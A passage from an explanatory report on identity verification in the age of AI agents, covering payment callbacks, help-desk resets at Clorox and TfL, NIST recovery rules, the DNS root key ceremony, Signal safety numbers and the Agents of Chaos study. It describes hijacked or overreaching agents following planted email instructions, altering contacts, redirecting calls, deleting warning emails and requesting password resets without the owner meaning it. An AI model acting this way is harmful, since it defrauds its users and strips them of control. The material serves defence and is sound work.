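| Memory or old paper | No | The person has changed number since |
| Company directory | Only with editing rights, though staff can often edit their own entries | Someone takes over a colleague's account and changes the entry |
| Contact book | Yes, with permission to edit contacts | The wrong number appears under the right name |
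| Email signature | Yes, because whoever writes the email writes the signature | The verifier calls the fraudster |

A phone number on paper is safe from an agent only if it came from the right person. J.P. Morgan tells customers not to use numbers from invoices or other documents that arrive by email or post, since a fraudster can print a letterhead. A business card that the client handed over in person is a much better source, as is a contract that predates the payment request.

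A company directory is a good compromise for large organisations, where nobody knows every number by heart. It is a weaker anchor if staff can change their own numbers after an ordinary login. An attacker with access to an executive's session could replace the executive's number with his own, then request a payment. Delaying such changes, or confirming them through the old number, removes most of this weakness.

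### An agent that can edit contacts

The contact book needs the most care because people trust it without thinking. The client's agent could change her number in the contact list she shares with her accountant, and so could the accountant's own agent if it followed an instruction planted in an email. The change syncs to the accountant's phone, and when he calls back by tapping her name, he doesn't see the digits and reaches the fraudster.

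The edit also makes the accountant's phone display the client's name when the fraudster calls from the new number. Text messages from that number may appear in the conversation with the client. The accountant may then see no reason to call back.

An agent can do the same damage without an attacker steering it. Told to keep the contact book up to date, it might copy a new number from the signature of a fraudulent email. The accountant then follows the guide's advice not to call the number in the email, but dials the same number from his contacts, which don't show where the entry came from.

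At this step of a callback, the agent on the verifier's side matters most. A client who keeps AI tools out of her own accounts can still lose the money through an agent in the accountant's.

Most tasks don't require an agent to change contacts, so the simplest protection is to deny it that permission. The accountant can also keep a handwritten list of phone numbers for the few people whose instructions can move large sums, and dial them by hand. He should treat a request to change a number on that list like a request to change bank details, and confirm it by calling the old number.

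### Someone else on the right number

The accountant can dial the correct number and still reach a fraudster who has taken control of the line. In a SIM swap, the fraudster persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to his own SIM card. He can also have the number moved to another phone company.

Call forwarding has much the same effect as a SIM swap and may be harder to notice. A SIM swap cuts off the victim's signal, while a phone with forwarding turned on stops ringing but can still make calls. Depending on the phone company, the owner can turn on forwarding from the handset or through an online account, and many office phone systems have a settings page for it. An agent that works in the owner's browser may be able to reach such a page, and if the page asks for an emailed code, an agent with access to the owner's email can supply it.

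The agent may not need to redirect calls if they also ring on a computer it controls. Some phones pass calls on to their owner's laptop, and messaging apps often run on both. A callback through WhatsApp reaches whatever devices are logged in to that account, so someone who has taken over the account can answer.

Calling the person on two lines, such as their mobile and then their office switchboard, helps because a fraudster would have to control both. Services that send codes by text can check whether a number's SIM has recently changed, as NIST advises, but an accountant normally can't.

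The voice that answers a call is now weak evidence of who is speaking. The Arup footage could not hold a conversation, but two years later Fideuram's president spoke on the phone with someone whose voice he took for that of a man he knew. If an accountant calls back to check a payment, a fraudster who has hijacked the line could answer in the owner's voice and use an AI agent with access to her email to get past the accountant's questions. The agent could not find a secret word that the owner and the accountant had agreed in person and never written down.

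A client might also let an agent answer her calls. If that agent had asked for the refund to go to a different account, the accountant's callback would reach the same agent, which might well confirm the details. The accountant would need to insist on speaking to the client herself.

Hijacking a line takes extra work, however. The fraudster has to do it for each victim shortly before the callback, and it may leave traces at the phone company. Accounts of the Arup, Fideuram and New York cases don't mention hijacking, probably because the fraudsters didn't need it. A callback on an old, independently sourced number would have made all these frauds considerably harder, though a determined attacker could still get around it.

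### Who bears the loss in the United States

US law gives companies a financial reason to make the call. One set of rules covers disputes between a customer and her bank, and another covers disputes between the payer and the intended recipient.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers most business wire transfers. If a fraudster tricks an authorised employee into sending a wire, the company has still authorised the payment and generally can't make its bank refund it. If an intruder sends the order instead, the bank generally has to refund the company unless the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

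Courts decide what is commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. In 2014 a federal appeals court applied this test to Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that had lost $440,000 to intruders. The company had declined its bank's offer to require two people for each wire, and the court ruled that it had to bear the loss.

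The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the intruder didn't get in through the customer's people or systems. That would be hard if the intruder had hijacked an AI agent the customer had connected to its accounts. So a company that gives an agent access to its bank accounts will probably bear the loss if the agent is hijacked, provided the bank did what it agreed to do.

In *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Development Corp.*, a 2025 California ruling, the defendants had agreed to settle an injury claim for $475,000, payable by cheque to the trust account of the plaintiff's lawyer. A week later, someone posing as that lawyer emailed the defendants' lawyers and asked for a wire transfer instead. The defendants' lawyers spoke by phone to an accomplice who claimed to be the other firm's "Head of Finance", then sent the money. The fraud was discovered when the real lawyer asked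 about the payment.

The defendants still owed the full $475,000. Wernick (2025) explains in *Risk Allocation in Fraudulent Funds Transfers to Cybercriminals* that the appeal court drew on the code's "imposter rule", which lets whoever bears a loss recover from someone whose lack of ordinary care contributed to it. Federal courts had used the idea to place such losses on the party best able to prevent the fraud, but no California court of appeal had decided the question.

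According to the law firm Proskauer, courts look for "red flags", including misspelt or spoofed addresses that a party overlooked and payment instructions that differ from earlier ones. They also ask whether the payer called to confirm. In this case, the request for a wire transfer contradicted the written settlement.

The defendants lost even though their lawyers had spoken to someone by phone. Neither Proskauer nor Wernick says who placed the call or where the number came from, but Wernick advises calling "a known person at a known number". The ruling doesn't make a callback an absolute defence, but a payer who can show that she dialled an old number from her own files is in a much stronger position than one who can show only that she spoke to someone.

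The courts also consider how well each side secured its computers. By that logic, if the accountant's agent had altered his contact book, this could count against him, and the client might have to bear part of the loss if her agent had let a fraudster into her mailbox.

### Second approvers and delays

Many companies require a second person to approve large payments. At the New York investment bank in the indictment, the gang allegedly tricked an employee into authorising a wire of about $2.85 million, but the back office stopped it. Brinsa notes that the indictment doesn't include the back office's reason. A bank in Rhode Island allegedly lost about $2.68 million to the same method a month later.

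A second person helps only by checking something that the first hasn't. At Fideuram, the finance director made the payments on the president's instruction, and there is no report that he checked the deal independently. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee misses one fraud in ten. Two employees who check independently would both miss one in a hundred, but if both call the same altered number from a shared contact book, they would still miss one in ten.

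The second approver should therefore find the number separately, preferably from a different kind of source. Brinsa suggests that someone who wasn't on the original call should confirm the receiving account, using information that the callers didn't supply. If the second approval is just a click in an app, an agent working in the approver's session might give it. A large payment therefore also needs a step that the agent can't perform, such as touching a security key.

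Delays help in a different way, by giving the real person time to find out. The owner of a swapped number may notice within hours that her phone has no signal, and a second callback the next day may reach her. Waiting also means the company can still stop the payment. After the money is sent, recovery depends on whether it is still in the receiving account when the fraud report arrives, as Il Post explains. Fideuram recovered a little over half of the money.

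But a delay helps only if someone uses it to check the request. Arup's employee had about a week, and the transfers went on until he asked head office. A company can make a check part of the delay by notifying someone outside the deal, ideally through a channel that an intruder in the requester's mailbox can't block. In Barracuda's case, the intruders hid the finance team's emails from the chief executive, so an emailed warning to him would have failed.

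Delays also hold up honest payments, and some deals are urgent, so it makes sense to apply them mainly to new recipients and changed bank details. That would have covered Fideuram's payments to unfamiliar accounts abroad without slowing the monthly payroll. Employees will also skip a delay if they fear getting in trouble for keeping the boss waiting, and the "Lawyer Call" script played on that fear. Brinsa argues that an employee who holds a wire should be able to count on the company's support even when the caller turns out to be the real boss.

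## Replacing lost credentials: by phone at Clorox, in person at Transport for London

When an approver loses his security key or a client forgets her password, someone has to let them back in without the usual proof. An impostor who can persuade that person doesn't need to defeat the login, so an account is no safer than its recovery procedure.

Clorox, the US maker of bleach and other household products, had a help desk that restored access for employees who were locked out. Cognizant, a large IT services firm, had run the desk since 2013. On 11 August 2023, according to Clorox, a criminal phoned the desk several times, asked for employees' credentials and got them. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* quotes one recording in which the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the operator offers to provide one.

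The operators allegedly reset passwords and the second login step, and changed the phone numbers that received texted codes. The codes would then go to the caller's phone, so the help desk would in effect have given him both factors. CPO Magazine reports that he explained his trouble with the second step by saying he was on an old phone.

The attack crippled Clorox's network and its ability to ship orders to retailers. Clorox puts the damage at about $380 million, including more than $49 million for repairs. Press reports attribute the attack to Scattered Spider, a loose group of hackers in North America and Britain known for deceiving help desks.

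### Clorox against Cognizant

Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court in July 2025. According to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*, Cognizant replied that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system" and had hired Cognizant only for a narrow help desk service, which it "reasonably performed". Clorox says Cognizant had repeatedly assured it that operators were following Clorox's procedures.

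In March 2026 a judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of its suit against Cognizant go ahead, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The judge has not decided whether Clorox's account is true.

The ruling matters to other companies because the 2013 contract capped the damages Clorox could claim, with an exception for gross negligence. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a law firm note, explains that the court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage. The court treated resetting credentials as a critical security function, though Cognizant might have preferred to call it routine administration. That seems right technically, since an operator who can replace both factors has as much control over an account as the login system does.

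### Would the required checks have worked?

Clorox says it had told the operators to send anyone who needed a new password to MyID, its own tool for verifying employees and letting them reset passwords. If MyID wasn't available, the operator had to ask for the caller's MyID username and manager's name. After the reset, the operator had to email both the employee and the manager.

These checks would at least have forced the caller to prepare. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist, said in a Reuters story in Carrier Management that if the callers really only had to ask, it was negligence and hardly social engineering. A caller with the staff directory, or an AI agent with access to the employee's mailbox, would have found most of the procedure easy.

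| Required step | Caller with a copy of the staff directory | Caller with an agent in the employee's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Use MyID | Depends on what proof the tool requires | Fails to stop him if the proof is an emailed code or link |
| Give the manager's name | Many directories list it | Any exchange with the manager reveals it |
| Give the MyID username | Easy if it follows from the name or email address | Old account notices may contain it |
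| Email the employee | May alert the employee | The agent can delete the message |
| Email the manager | May alert the manager | May alert the manager, unless the agent can reach that mailbox too |

The email to the manager is the hardest step to get around, but it goes out after the reset. By the time the manager reads it and asks the employee about it, the intruder may have been inside the network for hours. The employee may not see his own notice because the reset has locked him out of his mailbox, though the lockout might prompt him to call the help desk.

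The same message could prevent the theft if operators had to wait for the manager's answer. Clorox may have intended something like this. Security Boulevard describes the manager's name as a question for the caller, while CPO Magazine says operators were supposed to collect the name of a manager "to confirm with". An operator who only hears the right name learns that the caller has seen an organisation chart. If the operator phones the manager on a number from company records, an impostor also has to fool someone who probably knows the employee's voice and can walk over to the employee's desk.

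A caller can also exploit the fallback by claiming that MyID isn't working for him. Operators would have to check for themselves whether the tool was down, and a caller with a plausible story about an old phone would press them to skip the check.

An impostor who fails can also call again and reach a different operator. If, say, one operator in twenty skipped the checks, ten calls would have a 40% chance of reaching at least one who did. Websites limit wrong guesses automatically, but a help desk can limit repeat attempts only if operators record refused callers and read one another's notes before resetting anything.

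An agent could also get through the procedure without any criminal involved. If an employee told it to finish a report in a system that had locked the employee out, it might request a password reset in the employee's name. It would have the employee's username and manager's name, and it could confirm the request from the employee's mailbox. The help desk would then have issued a password to software, which the employee may never have intended.

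### Thirty thousand appointments in London

In September 2024, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's Underground and buses, required its staff to reset their passwords in person. A break-in the month before had also begun with a reset.

Owen Flowers, then 17, and Thalha Jubair, then 18, entered TfL's systems on 31 August and kept their access until 3 September. In *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026), a senior officer of Britain's National Crime Agency says they obtained partial login details for TfL employees from criminal marketplaces, then used social engineering to request a reset of the second login step, which took several attempts. Investigators link both men to Scattered Spider. In July 2026 a judge sentenced each to five and a half years in prison.

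On 12 September TfL announced "an all-staff IT identity check". On specialists' advice, it had reset every employee's account, so nobody could log in until someone had verified them. Croft (2024) reports in *TfL issues in-person password resets for its 30k staff* that TfL gave people time slots and dealt first with those most critical to running the network. TfL put the number of accounts at around 30,000, while Poireault reports over 27,000 employees.

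Resetting everyone's credentials makes sense if an organisation can't tell which accounts an intruder still controls. TfL's technology chief, Shashi Verma, told London Assembly members that even ten days into such an incident, nobody knows whether it is over. The GLA Oversight Committee's *Cybersecurity* (2026) includes his evidence in its report on security at the Greater London Authority, which shares some of TfL's systems.

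The stolen data also explains why TfL didn't do the resets by phone. According to SecAlerts, the stolen staff data consisted of directory details such as email addresses, job titles and employee numbers. Reuters gives the employee number as an example of what Cognizant's operators could have asked callers for. TfL's intruders now had those numbers, so a phone operator could not have used them to tell staff from intruders.

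### What the checkers compare a face with

An agent can't attend an appointment, so an outsider who controls one, or who has a stolen copy of the records, has to send a person. That person must show their face to a member of staff, and perhaps to a camera, and can impersonate only one employee at a time. An attacker in another country also has to find an accomplice. Few of the attacks so far would have been worth that trouble.

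The value of an in-person identity check depends on which documents the visitor shows and which records the checker uses. News reports about TfL's staff checks don't specify either.

A passport is strong evidence because its issuer is independent of the employer and no agent in the employer's systems can alter it. But it establishes only a name. The staff directory or personnel system links that name to an account, and someone with editing rights there can change the link. An intruder could add a fictitious employee under an accomplice's real name, and the accomplice could then present a genuine passport. If the checker looks at a staff photograph on a screen, the intruder could replace the photograph instead.

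So an appointment is vulnerable if it relies on a database that an attacker could edit. This mattered at TfL because Flowers and Jubair had worked to gain higher privileges in its systems. The reports describe theft of directory data and don't mention changes to it, but in the second week of September TfL could hardly have been certain that the data was unaltered.

An organisation in this position can check people against a copy of its staff list made before the break-in, preferably a printed one. It can also have managers come in and identify their own teams. The old list will lack recent recruits, and some managers will barely know their staff, but an agent can't alter a printed list or a manager's memory.

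NIST's guideline has organisations collect the evidence early. In addition to its login levels, NIST has a scale for how carefully an organisation first established who someone was, a step it calls identity proofing. At the top of that scale, the person attends a supervised session on site, where the organisation records a biometric characteristic such as a fingerprint. If she later loses the credentials for an account at the highest login level, Temoshok and colleagues require a successful comparison with that recording. The service may also ask for her documents again.

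A later visitor therefore has to match the physical features recorded at the first visit, so a good forged passport isn't enough. But the recording is a file, and the comparison is worthless if an intruder can replace that file with one of his own fingerprint. Organisations need to restrict changes to these files more tightly than access to the accounts they protect.

An in-person appointment protects the new password only until the employee uses it. If she logs in on a laptop where a hijacked agent is still running, the agent immediately gets a fresh session.

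### Delay, cost and who can't come

A reset by phone takes minutes, and the employee can get one from anywhere. An in-person appointment takes much longer to arrange and attend, though it isn't clear how much longer at TfL. As a rough illustration, fifty desks open eight hours a day would need 12.5 days to complete 30,000 ten-minute checks. Some TfL employees worked from home for all of September, and the Assembly's committee says the attack caused three months of disruption. TfL had rehearsed a cyberattack with its executives in June 2023, and said this helped greatly in settling who could make which decisions.

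The published costs are for the attacks, not specifically for the resets. The National Crime Agency puts TfL's losses and recovery costs at £29 million, and TfL counts another £10 million in lost income. The committee's estimate is £32 million. Computer Weekly's *TfL cyber attack cost over £30m to date* gives the most useful figure, £5 million over three months for incident response, investigation and security improvements. If that included everything TfL spent on the appointments, the appointments cost at most about £170 per employee.

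It probably left out the employees' own time. An hour of travel each would add 30,000 hours, six times what the checkers would have worked in the illustration above. Still, a few hours per employee is a small expense compared with another intrusion on this scale. Clorox's claimed loss works out at roughly $47,000 for each of its about 8,000 employees.

That doesn't justify an appointment for every forgotten password. A company could reserve them for administrators, finance staff and others whose accounts can do the most damage. But intruders often start with an ordinary account and use it to gain more access, as they did at TfL. Rom Carmel, who runs an access management company, told Security Boulevard that firms should remove permanent access rights and grant them only when people need them. He sells a product that does this, but the advice fits the problem, since a weaker recovery procedure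 is tolerable only for accounts that can't be used to reach anything important.

In-person appointments also exclude some people who could use a phone. TfL could reasonably assume that most of its staff were near London, but a company with employees in many countries can't assume that its staff are near one city. Someone who is in hospital, on parental leave or unable to travel because of a disability may go weeks without an account. A phone desk excludes other people, including many who are deaf or have difficulty speaking, and anyone who struggles to answer questions because of poor memory.

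A visit to the employee's home or a branch office keeps the benefit of meeting face to face. A video call is much easier to arrange, but the Arup fraud is a good reason not to treat it as equivalent. A company that makes exceptions should expect impostors to claim them, because an impostor who says he is too ill to travel is using the same technique as one who blames an old phone.

### NIST's ways back into an account

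NIST's rules, which neither Clorox nor TfL had to follow, include ways to recover an account remotely, such as codes that a user saves, receives or has sent to a trusted friend. A service may also offer its own method, such as talking to its staff, if it has analysed the risk and documented the method. A phone help desk is one such method, so the guideline largely leaves the quality of the help desk's questions to the organisation.

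The best protection is to avoid needing account recovery, so services should encourage users to keep at least two separate ways of logging in. Someone who loses a security key can then use a spare to replace it, without anyone having to judge whether her story is true.

Saved codes are meant to be kept on paper, and a service must cancel each one after use. But a user may request a replacement at any time, so an agent working in her logged-in account could request a new code and read it off the screen, even if the old one was in a drawer. The service must notify her when this happens, so she has a chance to find out.

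A user can recover an account through a trusted friend, whom NIST calls a recovery contact. The user registers the friend's address, the friend confirms it with a code, and the service sends later recovery codes there. The service may allow an extra 24 hours for the friend to pass a code on. This suits people who can't travel, but not those who have nobody to ask.

The friend, like the accountant, must then decide whether the person asking for the code is really the account's owner. A fraudster could phone him imitating the owner's voice, so he should call the owner back on a number he already has, or ask for a secret word they agreed on in person. An agent that reads the friend's mail could find the code without asking. An agent working in the owner's account might add a new contact controlled by an attacker, who could easily confirm the address. NIST recommends reminding users once a year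 to review their contacts, which is not often enough to catch this.

| Test | Questions asked by phone | Code sent to a recovery contact | Appointment in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the secret? | Usually, in the directory or mail | Only if it can see the contact's messages | There is no secret to read |
| Can it work it out from other records? | Often | No, the code is random | There is no secret to work out |
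| Can it operate the device or channel? | Yes, if it can call in a convincing voice | It can message the contact and ask for the code | No |
| Can it alter the record the verifier relies on? | Yes, if it can edit the directory | Yes, if it can change the registered contacts | Yes, if it can edit the record the checker uses |

The proof a service must demand before restoring access depends partly on how the person originally proved their identity. Temoshok and colleagues apply the stricter biometric rule only to people who did so in a supervised session on site. For people who proved their identity at either of the two lower levels, the recovery rules are the same whether the account can log in at the middle or the highest login level.

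Even if a woman protects her account with a hardware key, an agent can recover the account without the key if it finds a saved code in her notes file and an emailed code in her inbox. If she keeps the saved code on paper and the second code goes to a friend who calls her back, the agent has neither code, and nobody has to travel.

NIST makes it much easier to report a lost credential than to replace one. A user needs only one factor to report a loss, because failing to cancel a stolen credential usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. Help desk operators could likewise lock an account after a phone call but unlock it only after a stronger check. An impostor's call could then inconvenience an employee by locking them out, but it wouldn't give the impostor access to the account.

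## Fixing a cryptographic key in person: the DNS root ceremony and Signal safety numbers

If two people confirm each other's public keys in person, each can later check whatever the other signs, from any distance, for as long as the keys stay in use. As with a security key at login, anyone may know the public key, but only the holder of the private key can sign. The meeting establishes who that holder is. Internet engineers hold the best-documented meetings of this kind to protect the Domain Name System (DNS), which matches web addresses to computers. Two people can do something similar by comparing safety numbers in the messaging app Signal.

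### The key at the top of the naming system

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a computer. Its designers did little to stop forged answers, which can send a visitor to the wrong machine, so an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that expose forgeries. Each level authenticates the one below by publishing a fingerprint of that level's public key, a short value computed from the key that changes if the key does. The root zone, the list at the top, holds the fingerprint for .com, and .com holds the one for example.com. A resolver, the software that looks up names, starts at the root and works down.

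The root has no level above it, according to Cloudflare's *Root Signing Ceremony*, so nothing in the DNS can authenticate the root's own key, and someone has to install it in the resolver beforehand. *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, Austein and colleagues, 2005) calls such a key a trust anchor, "a starting point for building the authentication chain", and expects resolvers to get the first one by some trusted route outside the DNS. NIST also uses the term in this narrow, cryptographic sense. According to *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (Abley, 2016), the reason for trusting the key also lies outside the protocol. The root's operators try to supply that reason by letting outsiders watch the key ceremony.

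Two organisations share the signing. The US company Verisign holds the key that signs the root's contents and replaces it every three months. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds the root key, which signs only keys, including Verisign's. Because the root key has so little to sign, ICANN can keep it offline and use it only about four times a year.

### Who has to be in the room

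The private key is inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can destroy the key if someone interferes with them. The modules stay in locked safes at two sites, in Virginia and California. They are never connected to a network, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the keyholders.

At least seven people in four roles have to cooperate to use the key, according to the *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone. Three of the seven are crypto officers, volunteers from the internet community who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists at least 13 attendees, including stand-ins, an outside auditor and a Verisign representative.

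Verisign and IANA describe a ceremony that runs roughly as follows:

1. The ceremony administrator, who follows a published script, enters the safe room with an internal witness, who records every departure from it.
2. Two safe controllers open the safes, one containing the signing devices and the other the credentials.
3. Three of the seven crypto officers unlock their own deposit boxes with physical keys and take out smart cards in tamper-evident bags.
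4. The administrator starts a laptop from a read-only disc, connects a signing device and activates it with the three cards.
5. The laptop loads Verisign's list of keys to sign from a USB drive, and shows a fingerprint of the file as 32 words.
6. A Verisign employee, who has shown proof of identity and employment, reads out the words for the file Verisign sent. The others compare them with the screen.
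7. If they match, the device signs the keys for the next quarter.

The word list in Verisign's example begins "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk". Each word stands for one of 256 values, or 8 bits, so an attacker who swapped the file on its way to the ceremony would have no realistic chance of matching all 32 words. But the comparison protects the file only in transit. If an intruder had altered the request inside Verisign before anyone computed the words, the employee would read out words that matched the altered file.

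IANA says it chose the numbers so that the chance of finding enough dishonest people to misuse the key is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of them are dishonest. A rough calculation gives a chance of about 0.38% that at least three of seven officers are dishonest, and about 0.95% that both safes have a dishonest controller available, with two candidates for each safe. If only one person could fill each of the other two roles, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.25%. Multiplying these three chances gives about one in 11 million, though every additional stand-in raises the chance.

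The calculation's weakest assumption is that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, because a government could pressure everyone at once. The APNIC author has a related worry that US authorities could keep foreign keyholders from attending, since both sites are in the United States.

### A public record with nothing useful to steal

Almost everything about the ceremonies is public. Cameras film them from several angles, and since 2018 ICANN has streamed them live, according to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021). For the 12 August 2026 ceremony in California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the script, a copy annotated during the event, footage from three cameras, and logs from the laptop and the signing device.

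Even the PIN for the officers' smart cards is public, because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 on every card. An agent that had read all these files and the officers' private mail would still need the cards, the device and the people.

The record also lets outsiders check that nobody used the key between ceremonies. Each officer checks the bag that holds the smart cards for signs of tampering. Olaf Kolkman testified that he had done this in a piece for the Internet Society (2015), a non-profit that promotes an open internet. Most people will never meet Kolkman, but forging the record would require many people with separate reputations to lie on camera.

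These precautions can cause delays, and a failed safe lock once held up a ceremony for two days. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025) covers a worse case, in which ICANN loses the key altogether. Verisign would still have signatures for at least 33 days. ICANN would have to publish a replacement within 48 hours and give operators at least 30 days to install it.

### The key change of October 2026

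ICANN replaced the root key for the second time on 11 October 2026, as planned. Four days later it announced that the change was complete and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

The first change was due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it by a year because of "confusing signals" in the root server system (ICANN, *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps*, 2018). The original key was in use for eight years, and its successor for eight more.

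Nobody could visit every resolver in the world to install a new key, so the new key was signed with the old one. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that the new key first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically checked that it stayed there for 30 days before trusting it. The wait gives the real operator time to notice if a thief has used the old private key to add a key. A resolver whose owner installed the 2010 key could in principle have followed both key changes without any manual updates.

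Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of resolvers that send such data had adopted the new key. The figure excludes resolvers that send none. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, an article in the German trade newsletter Domain Brief, found no major disruption in the first days, and the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare worked. But a mail administrator reported that servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer find signed domains, and a user found that his router had only the old key. These systems failed safely, because they rejected genuine answers and did not start accepting forged ones.

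IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March. The August ceremony produced signatures both for going ahead with the key change and for backing out if it fails.

An agent can do little to compromise the root, but it might interfere on the user's device. With administrator rights on a laptop, it could replace the installed root key or point the laptop at a dishonest resolver. That would deceive only one household. Signatures also show only that a DNS answer matches the registry. IANA notes that DNSSEC cannot identify the legal entity behind a name, so the look-alike domain that attackers registered to phish Cloudflare's staff could have had valid signatures.

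### Comparing safety numbers

Suppose the accountant and his client use Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the devices at each end can read them. To encrypt, his phone needs her public key, and it gets that key from Signal's server. An attacker who controlled the server could exploit this:

1. He gives the accountant his own public key in place of the client's, and gives the client his own key in place of the accountant's.
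2. The accountant's phone encrypts a message with the attacker's key.
3. The attacker decrypts the message, reads or changes it, encrypts it again with the client's real key and sends it on.

Both phones show an ordinary encrypted chat during the attack, but their safety numbers reveal it. A safety number has 60 digits, 30 computed from each person's key, and normally both phones display the same one. During the attack, each phone computes the number from its owner's real key and the attacker's key, so the two numbers differ. To avoid this, the attacker would need a key that produces the same 30 digits as the real key it replaces, and there are 10³⁰ possibilities.

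The two can scan a code from each other's screens at their annual meeting, which takes seconds. Comparing the numbers inside the chat is useless, because the attacker can change those messages too. Reading the numbers over the phone is safer, though less so than before voice cloning. WhatsApp offers the same comparison, which it calls a "security code", and Apple added its version for iMessage, Contact Key Verification, in 2023.

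Unlike a family code word, a safety number doesn't have to stay secret. An agent that finds it in a screenshot can't use it to impersonate either person. The number may change when someone reinstalls the app, and because changes are usually innocent, people learn to ignore the notice. When the number changes, the accountant would do better to check it again before he acts on any payment instruction.

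### How many people manage it

Few people complete the comparison without help. Schröder and colleagues staged interceptions against 28 computer science students, and most failed to compare the keys correctly (*When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, 2016).

*Is that you, Alice?* (Vaziripour et al., 2017) studied 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Viber or Facebook Messenger. After hearing only about the threats, 14% found and completed the comparison of encryption keys. When the researchers also explained why the comparison mattered, 79% succeeded. A follow-up by the same group found that the comparison took about 11 minutes and that a redesigned Signal made it faster, but many participants were still unsure what it was for.

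These were small laboratory studies, and the apps have changed since. The researchers also asked participants to do the task. The share of users who would think of it on their own is probably much lower, as it was for families and code words.

### Public logs of keys

Key logs, also called key transparency, spare users most of the work of checking keys. WhatsApp announced one in 2023, and Apple's Contact Key Verification also relies on one. The provider keeps an append-only directory of every account's keys and regularly publishes one fingerprint of the whole directory. It can prove that the directory includes a particular key by sending a short chain of further fingerprints. Each step halves the number of entries left, so a proof for a directory of a billion accounts needs only about 30 fingerprints.

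A provider that wanted to give the accountant a false key for his client would have to enter it in the directory. Her phone checks her entry and would find a key it hadn't created. The provider could show each of them a different version of the directory, but then the published fingerprints would differ, and outside auditors could notice.

This protects people who will never scan a code, so it is the more useful safeguard for most users. It is weaker because it detects a false key after the fact, perhaps after the accountant has sent the money, and because it depends on someone acting on the warning. An agent that handles the client's notifications might dismiss the warning.

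### An agent on a verified phone

An agent that can see the client's screen can read her chats despite the encryption, and one that can type can send the accountant new bank details. His phone will correctly show that the message came from her verified key, because the key identifies her device regardless of who is typing.

A Signal safety number may not identify a single device. A laptop that a client links to her phone shares the phone's identity key, so her safety number with her accountant stays the same. In February 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that Russia-aligned groups had tricked people into scanning codes that linked the attackers' devices to their accounts. An accountant who had compared numbers with a client before such an attack would have seen no change. Signal has since hardened the linking process.

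| Test | DNS root key | Signal key, after comparing numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the secret? | No, it stays in offline hardware | Not from the chats, though malware on a linked computer might copy it |
| Can it work it out from other records? | No | No |
| Can it operate the device or channel? | No, at least seven people have to cooperate | Yes, if it controls the phone or a linked computer |
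| Can it alter the record the verifier relies on? | Only the copy of the public key on a machine it controls | A new key changes the number, but a newly linked device doesn't |

### Signal's objection to agents with device-wide access

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, centred her argument against AI agents on this problem at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025. Her example was an agent that finds a concert, books tickets, puts the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends. It would need access to the browser, credit card, calendar and messaging app, and nearly full control of the system. It would have to read all of this unencrypted, and an app's encryption can't protect messages from the system the app runs on. She also thought a powerful enough model would almost certainly run on a company's servers.

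Two months later, Signal's Windows app began blocking screenshots of chats by default because Microsoft's Recall feature regularly saved images of the user's screen. The block can interfere with accessibility software such as screen readers, so Signal lets users turn it off. An agent that operates the desktop might be able to turn it off too.

Companies that build such features mainly respond that users have a choice. Microsoft had already made Recall opt-in after earlier criticism, and Recall encrypts the saved images on the computer. Anthropic asks for approval for each app. Apple answers the worry about servers with a cloud system that, it says, doesn't keep users' data or let Apple staff see it. Screen readers have long had much of the access that Whittaker objects to, and many people could not use a computer without them.

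These are reasonable answers to concerns about privacy from the company. They protect the accountant less, because an agent that runs entirely on his client's laptop, with her approval, can still write to him in her name. Her consent also covers only her end of the conversation, because the accountant's agent can read whatever she sends him.

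## How an agent recognises its owner: the Agents of Chaos study

An agent also has to check identities, because anyone it takes for its owner can use everything it can access. This is difficult because the agent usually has only the channels its owner has connected, such as a mailbox and a chat account, and an intruder may already control those.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six such agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat services, tools and a memory made of text files. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on isolated virtual machines and had their own accounts with Proton Mail, an email service,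 and Discord, a chat service where they received most of their instructions.

Each agent had an owner, the person who set it up and controlled its machine. Chris owned Ash, and Andy owned Doug and Mira. The other researchers could write to the agents by chat or email. OpenClaw's instructions tell the model who its owner is but give it no way to verify that a message comes from that person. The agents could edit any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions.

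### A borrowed display name

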